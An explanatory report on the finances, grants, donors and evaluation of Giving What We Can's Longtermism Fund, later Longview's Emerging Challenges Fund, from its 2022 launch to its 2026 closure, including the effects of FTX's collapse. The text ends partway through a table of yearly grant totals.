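# Giving What We Can's Longtermism Fund: money raised, money granted and donors, 2022 to 2026

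## The fund's launch in August 2022 and how donations reached it

The Longtermism Fund was a charitable fund that pooled many people's donations and let grantmakers decide where the money went. Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy launched it on 11 August 2022 so that ordinary donors could support work on risks from artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear war. It was named after longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the lives of future generations is a leading moral priority. It became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023, when Longview took full charge of it, and it closed to new donations in 2026. By then more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million, according to the closing notice on Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page.

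Giving What We Can is a nonprofit that encourages people to give more, and to give to the charities that do the most good. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers at the University of Oxford, founded it in 2009 with Bernadette Young, then a physician in training, according to its *Transparency* page. It is best known for the 10% Pledge, still called the Giving What We Can Pledge in 2022, which is a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. More than 7,500 people had signed by June 2022, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

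The organisation also runs a website where anyone, pledger or not, can donate to many charities and funds. EA Funds, a separate project with four grantmaking funds of its own, ran this donation platform until a restructuring that began in late 2021. EA Funds kept its grantmaking, and Giving What We Can (2022) released its own version of the platform in April 2022, four months before the Longtermism Fund launched.

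Longview Philanthropy advises major donors, and researches and recommends grants for them. Private philanthropists and foundations, including the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pay for its operations, according to the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* entry.

Giving What We Can helped to create the fund. At the start, it collected the donations and wrote the grant reports and public updates, while Longview did the research and chose the grants. According to the fund's first grants report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), Longview's staff look for cost-effective opportunities as part of their general work for donors, which takes thousands of hours a year, and then pick the ones that fit the fund's scope. The fund took no applications at launch.

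### The path of a donation

Donors could give to the fund through Giving What We Can's website. Giving What We Can charged no fee to donors or to the organisations it recommended, and covered its own costs from donations and foundation grants. Only payment companies took a share of donations. Processors such as Stripe and GoCardless set fees for cards and direct debits, while bank transfers carry no fee, according to Giving What We Can's page *What fees are charged on donations?*

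Legally, the $100 was a gift to a registered charity. It did not belong to Longview, and Giving What We Can was not yet a legal entity, so it could not receive the money. Giving What We Can was a project of a British charity that also housed several other organisations. In the United States, its parent was a sister charity. The British charity was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until 17 August 2022, six days after the fund's launch, when it took the name Effective Ventures Foundation. Giving What We Can told donors in its *Announcement* (2022), published that September, that they might see the new name when they paid.

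The charity that receives a donation controls it. According to Giving What We Can's general account of the platform, the charity usually follows the donor's choice of fund but must keep the final decision, because sanctions might block a grant, for example, or a programme might have ended. In such a case, the charity looks for a comparable project.

The $100 then went into a pool with other people's gifts, and Longview recommended how to spend the pool. The charity carried out its own checks on the proposed recipient before making the grant, and its grant agreements required recipients to comply with the law. The pledger's $100 stayed in the fund for a few months, as the fund announced its first grants on 20 December 2022, for payment in January 2023.

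Giving What We Can later adopted a quarterly timetable for grants to the programmes on its platform. It generally pays out one quarter's balance during the next, according to its page *How do I know that my donations are making it*. A balance below 25,000 dollars, pounds or euros rolls over, but every programme receives its balance at least once a year.

Effective Ventures held platform donations as restricted money, which it could spend only on the purposes donors had given for. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* lists these donations under "GWWC Grantmaking", apart from the budget for Giving What We Can's own operations. That heading covers gifts to every charity and fund on the platform, with no separate line for the Longtermism Fund. The charity recorded no spending under the heading that year, although the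 fund announced its first grants in December 2022, so the charity presumably booked those grants elsewhere or made them through the American charity. The audited accounts therefore cannot confirm the fund's totals, which come from what Giving What We Can and Longview published.

Longview was also a project of Effective Ventures when the fund began. For almost eighteen months, Giving What We Can, which collected the donations, and Longview, which chose the grants, were legally part of the same British charity. Longview left on 1 February 2024 and Giving What We Can on 31 August 2024, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

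By then, Giving What We Can had set up charities in Britain and the United States. Website donations switched to the British charity a few days before the formal separation. Giving What We Can's *Changes to Your Dutch Periodic Gift Agreement*, a notice to donors in the Netherlands, states that gifts made after 26 August 2024 go to Giving What We Can UK instead of Effective Ventures. For donors using the website, the main visible change would have been the name on the receipt.

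### Donors the fund was meant for

Longtermist donors could already give to a pooled fund on the same platform, the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds ran. It made small and medium-sized grants to individuals and young organisations, often to early-career researchers. A former chair of the fund wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that it was among the first grantmakers to make small grants to individuals. It was the most popular longtermist option among Giving What We Can's members.

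Many of its grants, such as stipends for unknown researchers, were hard for donors to judge without knowing the field. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) expected many donors, especially newcomers, to prefer larger organisations whose work takes less background to understand. The new fund would support work that reduced existential and catastrophic risks or that promoted and applied longtermist ideas. Within that scope, it would look for organisations that had a clear public case for their cost-effectiveness or would benefit from having many donors instead of one large backer.

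The announcement gave four examples of likely recipients:

- the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics;
- the Council on Strategic Risks, for its work on nuclear weapons policy;
- the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group that studies how to make AI systems safe;
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation.

All four were established institutions simple enough to describe to a stranger in one sentence, which is roughly what "legible" meant in discussions of the fund.

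MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism for general readers, and the fund's organisers expected the idea to become much more mainstream. People persuaded by the book would want to act on it, and for most of them donating would be easier than changing careers. Townsend and colleagues wrote that "in the best case" the fund could follow a similar trajectory to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that by 2022 was directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had drawn on more than a hundred thousand individual donors. They set no target or date. The fund eventually had 2,000 donors, about a fiftieth of GiveWell's number.

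They also planned to make grants about once a quarter. But two days after the launch, Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, wrote in a comment that payouts would probably come twice a year, and by December the plan was to publish a grants report about every six months.

### Two objections at the launch

In a comment posted the day the announcement appeared, Nuño Sempere was unsure about favouring grants that are easy to explain. Sempere thought this might help longtermism grow but would exclude some opportunities, and had an intuition that these might include the best ones.

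Another commenter, Linch, answered that the loss was smaller than it looked, because skilled grantmakers who found an excellent but obscure project could pass it to another funder. Sempere called this a good point. Caleb, from EA Funds, added that such projects already had good options in the Long-Term Future Fund and in a regranting programme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The regranting programme ended when FTX collapsed three months later.

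Townsend conceded that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might well be more cost-effective than a typical grant from the new fund, though this was hard to know before the new fund had made any. But Townsend argued that plenty of good work was easy to explain, and that some organisations would rather take money from a broad base of donors than from a single foundation. This is a reasonable case for having both funds. The older fund could still have been the better choice for a donor who had only one gift to make and was happy to trust specialists with obscure grants.

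Another objection was that donations to the fund might be fungible with Open Philanthropy's money, meaning they could replace it instead of adding to it. If the fund gave $70,000 to an organisation that Open Philanthropy already supported, Open Philanthropy might cut its own grant by $70,000. The recipient would be no better off, and the donors would in effect have funded whatever Open Philanthropy supported next.

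Townsend and colleagues raised the problem themselves and accepted that major funders would often react this way. They thought it did little harm, because the freed money would go to similar work, but they warned that people who did not share the large funders' values might not want to donate. They also expected the problem to shrink if the fund grew, since it could then afford to find recipients that nobody else was supporting.

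Their last argument was that good work lacked funding. The Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm for longtermist projects, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round, and funders could lower their bar if the field had more money. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence for this, because it does not show how good the rejected applications were. The argument about freed money is stronger, but it means that a gift to the fund partly supported the priorities of Longview and Open Philanthropy, whatever names appeared in the grants report. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page kept a version of this warning after the name change.

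In another exchange, Sempere noted that none of the fund's listed managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. Townsend replied that all of Longview's staff would contribute, and that grants in those fields would rely heavily on outside experts, including Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. Consulting them was a sensible way to cover the gap in expertise, but it also made the fund more likely to choose organisations that the large funders already knew.

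### Measures of the fund's size

Published figures for the fund count four different things:

- Raised: donations that the fund had received up to a stated date.
- Granted: money that the fund had announced for a recipient, whether or not the recipient had been paid.
- Disbursed: money that had reached the recipient.
- Cumulative donors: everyone who had given at least once since the launch. Someone who gave $10 in 2022 and never returned still counts towards the final 2,000.

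By 20 December 2022, the fund had raised over $175,000 from 295 donors and granted $175,000, but it had not paid any of it out because the first payments were due in January.

Effective Ventures recorded a grant as soon as it had given the recipient a valid expectation of the money, so the yearly grant spending in its accounts is closer to the amount granted than to the amount disbursed. It also reported in pounds, while the fund reported in dollars.

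## The first year's donations and grants, and the collapse of FTX

In its first year, the Longtermism Fund raised over $750,000 and granted $737,000. Giving What We Can published donor and donation totals with each of that year's two rounds of grants. In December 2022, it reported 295 donors and over $175,000 in donations. In August 2023, as the first anniversary approached, it reported 598 donors and over $750,000 since the launch.

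FTX collapsed after the fund's launch but before the first count, and its grants for work on the same risks ended. The fund's income rose afterwards, but fewer people took Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge in 2023 than in any year since 2019.

### The first nine grants

| Announced | Recipient | Work supported | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | Graduate students and other researchers in AI safety | $70,000 |
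| December 2022 | SecureBio | Biosecurity research, an air sanitisation trial and a policy unit | $60,000 |
| December 2022 | Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team | Research on existential risks | $30,000 |
| December 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear weapons policy and fellowships | $15,000 |
| August 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | Testing whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes | $220,000 |
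| August 2023 | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | Research on how AI systems work internally | $110,000 |
| August 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme | A workshop on discouraging states from developing biological weapons | $100,000 |
| August 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | Part of the salary of a director of research and administration | $80,000 |
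| August 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | A project on how crises could escalate to nuclear war | $52,000 |

The four December grants total $175,000, because Longview based the amounts on what the fund had received by that day. Giving What We Can briefly posted the wrong grant sizes on the EA Forum before correcting them. The five August grants total $562,000. Across the two rounds, Longview committed about 98% of the $750,000 raised, leaving almost no reserve.

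AI work received 40% of the money in December and 59% in August. Longview chose the split, so the change is not evidence of what donors preferred.

Some of the August grants also addressed the worry that the fund's money would merely replace a larger funder's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative could spend its $100,000 only on a project that was unlikely to go ahead without the grant. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics generally had to spend its government and foundation money on research itself, and had reported difficulty paying for an administrative post. The worry applies more to ARC Evals, the largest recipient, which needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months. The fund's $220,000 could cover only a small part of that, and larger funders might have supplied the $220,000 anyway.

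### Average gifts and monthly income

Donors had given an average of about $590 each by December 2022 and about $1,250 by August 2023. Both averages are slightly low because Giving What We Can reported only that donations were "over" a round number.

Because the donor count is cumulative, the average would rise over time even if nobody increased their giving, so the rise doesn't show that people were making larger gifts. Dividing the $575,000 that arrived between the two counts by the 303 new donors gives about $1,900 each, but this overstates what the new donors gave, because an unknown part of the money came from the original 295 donors giving again.

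The average donation may also be misleading because a few people may have given much of the money. Giving What We Can's evaluation of its work in 2020–2022 found that less than 1% of its donors gave half of all the money it recorded in donations. If the fund had the same pattern, about six people would have given $375,000 of its first $750,000, and the other 592 would have averaged about $630. Giving What We Can did not publish the distribution for the fund, so a typical gift could have been much smaller than either average.

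Monthly income is a better guide to the fund's growth. The fund received roughly $41,000 a month up to 20 December 2022 and roughly $72,000 a month over the following eight months. But the later period includes the last eleven days of December, when many Americans donate in time to claim that year's tax deduction. Some of the increase may be seasonal, and one or two large gifts could account for much of the rest.

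### Late payments and the missing line in the accounts

In August 2023 Giving What We Can wrote that it should not have promised the first four recipients their money in January, because it did not fully control the timing. In December it was still checking the recipients and agreeing terms with them, and some recipients also had to check the fund themselves. At least some payments were presumably late, although Giving What We Can gave no dates for them.

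For the second round, the fund waited until all five recipients had passed the checks before announcing any grants. This contributed to the August report's two-month delay, for which Giving What We Can apologised. Some of the final agreements were still unsigned when the report came out, so although the fund had granted $737,000 by then, it may have paid out little more than the first $175,000.

Effective Ventures' accounts do not settle the matter. For the year to June 2023, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) named only institutions that received at least £100,000. The December grants were all smaller, so any that the British charity made are probably included in a £2.3 million line for small grants.

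Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Notes to the Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) have no line for the fund either, and both sets of accounts leave out the American sister charity.

### What FTX was and what its collapse removed

Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, founded FTX in 2019. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, when it could not return its customers' deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

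The FTX foundation's Future Fund had been one of the main funders of the kinds of organisation that the Longtermism Fund supported. FTX's collapse ended the Future Fund, and organisations with FTX grants faced possible demands to return the money.

Effective Ventures, one of those organisations, had received £1.5 million from FTX's foundation in the year to June 2022 and £2.8 million the following year, and one of its trustees was the foundation's chief executive. After the collapse, it set aside the FTX money it had received that year. In November 2023 it agreed to pay £3.3 million to the bankruptcy estate, and the money it had set aside covered the payment. Donations to the Longtermism Fund were restricted to other purposes, and there is no sign in the accounts that any of them went towards the settlement.

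Donors still had reason to hesitate. In December 2022 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures, the charity through which donors gave to the fund. The inquiry was still open in March 2024. By the winter of 2022, the public also associated the fund's cause with Bankman-Fried.

### The fund's income after the collapse

The fund's monthly income rose by about three-quarters between the two counts, which is weak evidence against a general withdrawal by its donors. The fund was three months old when FTX failed, so there is no earlier year for comparison. The first count also combines the three months before the collapse with more than five weeks after it. Donations could have dropped sharply in November and recovered by spring without either count showing it.

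The rise also has several possible explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in 2023 leading AI researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. People newly worried about AI could give to the fund without knowing the field. Others may have wanted to help fill the gap left by FTX. The fund was also new and becoming better known.

Longer records exist for pledges and for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that the fund's organisers had hoped to emulate. Giving What We Can's data show how many pledges started each year, including Trial Pledges, which are temporary commitments to give. GiveWell published its receipts for 2021 and 2022, and its *Metrics 2024* adds those for 2023 and 2024, as well as Open Philanthropy's contributions. The 2025 figures come from Giving What We Can's *announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*.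 GiveWell's years run from February to January.

| Year | New 10% Pledges | New Trial Pledges | GiveWell: total raised | GiveWell: from Open Philanthropy | GiveWell: from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,231 | 998 | $595 million | $300 million | $295 million |
| 2022 | 1,520 | 978 | $603 million | $350 million | $253 million |
| 2023 | 584 | 481 | $355 million | $100 million | $255 million |
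| 2024 | 790 | 781 | $415 million | $108 million | $307 million |
| 2025 | about 1,100 | 43% more than in 2024 | $616 million | $100 million | $516 million |

The 2025 pledge figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* (2025) reports almost 900 new 10% Pledges in 2024, compared with 790 in the table, probably because it counts people when they sign rather than when their pledge begins. On that basis, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the growth in 2025 at 24%.

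### New and existing pledgers

New 10% Pledges fell by 62% in 2023, and new Trial Pledges fell by half. The timing is consistent with an effect from FTX's collapse, but 2022 had been an exceptional year. William MacAskill's book brought longtermism and effective altruism wide publicity that summer, and some of the fall would have happened anyway as the attention faded. The 2023 total was close to those of 2018 (618 pledges) and 2019 (533).

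Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* gives two reasons for the slowdown: the effective altruism movement was growing more slowly, and the organisation did not focus on recruiting pledgers until early 2024. The FTX scandal could have slowed the movement's growth, so these reasons do not rule it out as a cause.

Falling markets are a less convincing explanation for the drop in pledges. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by about a third in 2022 and bitcoin by nearly two-thirds, but pledges rose that year. Both markets regained most of their losses in 2023, when pledges fell. The pledge is also a share of income, which for most people depends more on salary than on share prices. Concern about AI also grew in 2023, but evidently did not bring in enough new pledgers to prevent the fall.

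People who had already pledged seem to have carried on much as before. Among those who pledged in 2019, 39% recorded a donation in their third year, which fell almost entirely before FTX collapsed. Among those who pledged in 2021, 44% recorded a donation in their third year, which fell entirely after the collapse. Only 103 of the 10% Pledges formally ended in 2023 and 2024, out of about 8,300 that had begun by the end of 2022.

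The number of pledges formally ended understates how many people stopped giving, since a pledger can stop without telling anyone. Giving What We Can's surveys found little sign that most pledgers who recorded no donations were giving elsewhere. But it was common for pledgers to stop this way long before FTX collapsed, and the rates at which earlier pledgers recorded donations do not show it becoming more common among them.

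Of the people who pledged in 2022, 63% recorded a donation in their first year, compared with 71% for each of the two previous years' groups, and the 2022 group was still behind in its second year. The scandal may have put some of them off soon after they signed, or the publicity of 2022 may have attracted people who were less committed to begin with.

Giving What We Can's estimate of the donations it generated per dollar spent also fell, from $30 in 2020–2022 to $6 in 2023–2024, though giving itself did not fall fivefold. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) attributes the change to a rise of about 150% in costs, fewer new pledges and several changes of method, including excluding more gifts from major donors.

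### Donations through the platform

It is harder to tell whether donations through Giving What We Can fell after the collapse. In 2023 and 2024 together, pledgers gave $66.9 million, including donations they reported making elsewhere. People without a pledge gave another $23.5 million through the website. Both figures are in 2024 dollars and leave out some of the largest donors. With everyone included, recorded giving was over $80 million in 2024 alone.

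The evaluation for 2020–2022 does not give totals comparable to the later ones. Its main figures, $26 million from pledgers and $19 million from other donors, are estimates of what people gave because of Giving What We Can, which is less than everything they gave. Comparing them with the later totals would suggest a large increase in giving that may not have happened.

Effective Ventures' accounts offer a rough check. Its British income under the EA Funds heading fell from £12.3 million in the year ending June 2023 to £4.3 million the following year, while income under the Giving What We Can heading rose from £2.9 million to £8.4 million. Much of this shift was probably donations moving from one heading to the other after the two projects separated. Combined income fell by about a sixth, from £15.2 million to £12.7 million. The comparison is weak because more than half of the earlier year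 came after FTX collapsed and the totals can include grants from large funders.

Slightly more than 10% of the donations recorded in 2020–2022 went to "creating a better future", the category that covered catastrophic risks. About another 20% went to several causes at once or to unknown ones. Because "creating a better future" was a small part of Giving What We Can's total, many donors could have left longtermist causes without much effect on the platform as a whole.

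### GiveWell without Open Philanthropy

GiveWell's receipts fell by $248 million in 2023 because Open Philanthropy gave $250 million less. Other donors together gave slightly more than the year before, so the fall does not show that donors were abandoning effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy gave unusually large sums in 2021 and 2022, and GiveWell describes the later amounts as a return to the 2020 level. Much of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Facebook's parent company lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. The collapse of FTX may have had an indirect effect, by leaving Open Philanthropy with more organisations to support.

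Other donors cut their giving a year earlier, by 14% in GiveWell's 2022 year. FTX collapsed early enough to affect that winter's donations, but technology shares and cryptocurrencies had been falling since the beginning of the year, and the annual figures are too coarse to separate the two effects. These donors gave 20% more in 2024 and 68% more in 2025, when cuts to foreign aid gave them a new reason to donate.

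These donors include family foundations as well as people giving small amounts. GiveWell also directs most of its money to malaria and other health problems in poor countries. Its figures suggest that FTX did no lasting damage to that kind of giving, but longtermist giving may have fared differently, since a donor could lose faith in longtermism and still pay for mosquito nets.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's appeal for money

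The Long-Term Future Fund, the older pooled fund for the same cause, was short of money in the summer the Longtermism Fund reported its growth. It had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023 and had been spending about $1 million a month. In their payout report that August, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) appealed for at least $10 million for the coming year. They had paused roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met their standard.

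The fund had already raised that standard at the end of 2022, because less money was available for longtermist projects in general. The new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. This is the clearest sign of FTX's effect on the field, but it does not show that small donors had withdrawn. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023, so the fund would have needed more money even if its income had held steady.

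The Long-Term Future Fund was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45% of its funding in 2022. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered to give the fund $2 for every $1 from small donors over six months, up to $3.5 million. The offer made the Long-Term Future Fund more attractive to small donors just as the Longtermism Fund finished its first year.

The Longtermism Fund was raising $72,000 a month, about 7% of what the Long-Term Future Fund was spending. Even if all of its new income had come from donors responding to the loss of FTX, it would have filled very little of the gap.

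## The fund's place among Giving What We Can's recommendations from November 2023

In 2023 Giving What We Can began to check the work of the organisations whose advice it passed on to donors. Until then, it had recommended several charities because a "trusted evaluator" recommended them. The new project, "evaluating the evaluators", started with two organisations or funds in each of three areas: global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. For catastrophic risks, it chose the Long-Term Future Fund and the Longtermism Fund. Longview was a natural candidate because six of 16 other fundraisers named it when Giving What We Can asked which new evaluators they might rely on after a favourable review.

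### A conflict of interest and a new name

Giving What We Can evaluated a fund that it had started and publicised, and whose grantmaker it had chosen. In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) listed this conflict of interest first among the evaluation's limitations and added that both organisations were still part of Effective Ventures. Michael Townsend, the evaluation's main author, was also the first-named author of the fund's launch announcement and had defended the fund against critics in 2022.

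Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can decided to give up its role in running the fund. Longview took full ownership, and Giving What We Can wrote to past donors on 28 November 2023 about the change and the fund's new name, the Emerging Challenges Fund. The grantmaking stayed much the same, and the main difference was that Longview would now publish its own grants reports.

Some people suspected that concern about longtermism's public image was behind the change. In *Tom Barnes's quick takes*, Barnes noted that effective altruist organisations were talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks, and guessed that this concern explained almost all of the shift. A researcher at Giving What We Can replied that it had stepped back from the fund to evaluate Longview more independently, not to avoid the association with longtermism. The researcher also said that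 Giving What We Can had renamed its cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks" to include donors with other motivations. The reply explains the handover, which did not in itself require renaming the fund.

Giving What We Can no longer had to promote a fund it was assessing, but a favourable verdict would still suggest that it had been right to start the fund and choose Longview. It recommended the fund partly because the fund suited a wide range of donors, as Giving What We Can had designed it to do. Townsend acknowledged the problem but still counted the fund's suitability for many donors in its favour.

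### What the researchers could see

The evaluation covered Longview's grantmaking in general as well as the fund's own grants. A donation to the fund might free up money for Longview's other grants, so the donation's value depended partly on how good those grants were and how well Longview coordinated with other funders.

Longview gave the researchers some private information about all of the fund's grants. They saw almost the whole case for several grants. For the rest, they saw what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some of its internal considerations. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, Longview's internal procedures, and an annotated list of its advisers. Longview had removed identifying details from some key considerations because they were sensitive.

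Townsend described two grants without naming the recipients. Another funder had referred the first to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview consulted two independent advisers, checked references for the people involved and made later funding depend on the first year's results. The researchers looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no important ones, but the work was technical and they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

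Longview had made the second grant several years earlier, outside the fund, to an organisation the researchers knew. For this grant, they could check Longview's forecasts against public information, and the recipient had done at least as well as Longview predicted. Longview's assessment of the people running the project included no negative points, which the researchers took as a sign that it was somewhat unbalanced.

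These examples are encouraging, but two grants are weak evidence about a whole portfolio. The researchers also saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, so they had little evidence of how it rejected weaker proposals. They saw only indirect evidence of Longview's coordination with other funders.

The researchers had little time to look further. The 2023 evaluations averaged about ten researcher-days per organisation, much of which went on planning, internal discussions and correspondence. The researchers had some experience of grantmaking in the field but no deep expertise across it, and they consulted outside reviewers only once they had a draft. Two of the three reviewers they thanked worked at Founders Pledge, which ran a competing fund for catastrophic risks.

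The report criticised Longview for investigating some grants less thoroughly than others. Longview also had no standard measure of a grant's benefits and no fixed threshold for funding. It ranked the available options informally and funded the best. Townsend accepted this as reasonable for an organisation that made few grants.

Another criticism was of the public grant reports, which Giving What We Can had written. In almost every case where the researchers could see the internal reasoning, Longview had considered the arguments against the grant, but the reports had left them out. Donors in the first year had therefore read a more one-sided case for the grants than Longview had used to make its decisions. Townsend accepted much of the blame for the omissions.

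### No clear winner

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended both the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It found "no clear, justifiable reasons" to think that a donor's extra dollar would do more good at one than at the other.

Townsend wrote that the team had been unable to make a useful comparison of the two funds' cost-effectiveness, so the recommendations did not imply that the funds were equally good. The standard for a recommendation was also modest. Giving What We Can had originally asked whether an evaluator reliably found "the most cost-effective" opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could meet that test if taken literally. Giving What We Can explained that it meant only that it had evaluated no clearly better alternative. In this field it had evaluated only two funds, and it had not yet examined the one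 run by Founders Pledge.

The evaluation did identify differences that could matter to a particular donor:

| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recipients | Larger organisations | Individuals and newer, smaller projects |
| Share of grants for AI risks | Lower | Higher |
| Number and size of grants | Fewer and larger | More and smaller |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
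| Room to improve its processes | Less | More |
| Likelihood of replacing another funder's money | Higher | Lower |

Townsend noted that better processes do not necessarily produce better grants. Donors who wanted to fund work that would not otherwise happen had a reason to choose the Long-Term Future Fund. The Emerging Challenges Fund better suited donors who wanted more investigation behind each grant and didn't mind if some of their money freed up Open Philanthropy's money for other uses.

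After studying both funds, Townsend also withdrew the concession made at the launch that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might be more cost-effective.

### Recommendations from 2023 to 2026

Giving What We Can published its new list of recommendations on 27 November 2023. After the evaluation, it continued to recommend the Longtermism Fund but dropped several charities because it now wanted to rely only on evaluators it had examined.

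Giving What We Can completed three evaluations in 2024, all in global health or animal welfare. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* continued to recommend both catastrophic-risk funds based on the previous year's work, but dropped The Humane League's chicken welfare campaigns, partly because the evidence for them was out of date. Giving What We Can was willing to rely on an older evaluation of a grantmaker because it expected a grantmaker's approach to change more slowly than an individual charity's programmes. That is plausible over one year, though Longview had only just taken over the fund's communications when the 2023 evaluation came out. Giving What We Can's page for Longview Philanthropy's fund still labelled it a "Recommended Fund" after the fund published its 2024 annual report.

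The 2025 round again covered other organisations. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* reports on GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that focuses on wellbeing. The research team spent about 20 researcher-days on each, twice the earlier average. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, the team named both catastrophic-risk funds among its next priorities because it had last evaluated them in 2023. Both funds closed before the team could re-evaluate them, which ended their recommendations in 2026. The Longtermism Fund had stayed recommended until then on the basis of one short evaluation.

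### One default for donors who did not want to choose

Giving What We Can recommended two funds, which left donors to choose between them, and many had already found such choices difficult. *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (2023) therefore introduced a default fund for each cause area. The default for catastrophic risks was the Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can pooled the donations and planned to split them equally each quarter between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors could set up a monthly gift and let Giving What We Can redirect it if its research favoured other funds.

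One reader asked why donors needed another layer, since EA Funds already offered a fund for each cause. Its advantage was that Giving What We Can could change the recipients without asking donors to change their instructions. Giving What We Can did not change the Risks and Resilience Fund's two recipients before they announced their closure.

Another reader objected to the even split in Giving What We Can's default animal welfare fund, arguing that if it trusted a grantmaker, it could give that grantmaker the whole budget. Giving What We Can answered that it could not justify calling either recipient better than the other, and it made a similar case for dividing the catastrophic-risk money. Townsend added that both recipients could grant millions of dollars a year and had room for more, so the new money was unlikely to exhaust their good opportunities. Giving What We Can might reconsider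 the split if its default fund began to fund a large share of either one's grants.

### More than $1 million in transfers

Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists the money it passed on. For the first two rounds, it gives the balance of the default fund and states that half went to each recipient. Later transfers appear individually. The amounts sent to the Emerging Challenges Fund up to mid-2026 were:

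| | Dollars | Pounds | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the balance from the last quarter of 2023 | $55,624 | £7,904 | – |
| Half of the balance from the first quarter of 2024 | $50,394 | £33,441 | – |
| Later transfers | $619,456 | £174,895 | €61,088 |
| **Total** | **$725,474** | **£216,240** | **€61,088** |

The total is about $1.07 million, assuming rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro. Exchange rates moved over the period, but the total would be just over $1 million even if a pound and a euro had each been worth only one dollar.

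The money did not always arrive on schedule. Giving What We Can expected to combine the balances from the second and third quarters of 2024 into one round, in late 2024 or early 2025, because it was separating from Effective Ventures. In 2025 the two recipients were also paid at different times. The Emerging Challenges Fund received about $325,000 in July and smaller dollar transfers in October and December. The Long-Term Future Fund received $376,775.23 in December, exactly the sum of those three transfers. Across the whole list, the itemised amounts for the two funds match to the cent in each currency, so only the timing of the payments differed.

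The July transfer accounts for about 30% of everything the Emerging Challenges Fund received from the default fund. An equal share went to the Long-Term Future Fund, so donors must have given about $650,000 in total. By comparison, the default fund's dollar balance in the first quarter of 2024 was about $101,000. A single large gift or money left over from earlier quarters could explain much of the difference, so the July figure is not good evidence of a sudden increase in the number of ordinary donors.

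### Donors who had not chosen the fund by name

The default fund provided a large part of the Emerging Challenges Fund's income. It transferred $1.07 million, equal to almost two-fifths of the roughly $2.8 million that the Emerging Challenges Fund granted after its first year, although some of the transferred money may still have been held for the final round of grants.

The proportion looks similar for 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year. Transfers from the default fund between March and October 2025 totaled about $600,000 at the same exchange rates, or 40% of the total if Longview included them. By then the default fund was arguably providing the "large proportion" that Townsend had said might be a reason to reconsider the split, but Giving What We Can kept it.

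People who gave to the Risks and Resilience Fund chose a cause and trusted Giving What We Can to find the recipients. Some may never have heard of the Emerging Challenges Fund. Their donations are better evidence of confidence in Giving What We Can's advice than of demand for a fund run by Longview.

It is unclear whether these people are included in the 2,171 donors, or in the "more than 2,000" in Longview Philanthropy's closing message, and this affects the average gift. Dividing $1.5 million by 2,171 gives about $690. If the $1.5 million includes the transfers but the donor count excludes these people, direct donors gave about $900,000, or roughly $415 each.

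## Donors, donations and grants from late 2023 to the closure in 2026

By the end of 2024 the fund had granted about $2.2 million, roughly three times its first-year total. It had granted more than $3.5 million by the time Longview announced the fund's closure in 2026.

| Year | Recipients | Granted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | $175,000 | $175,000 |
| 2023 | 8 | $732,000 | $907,000 |
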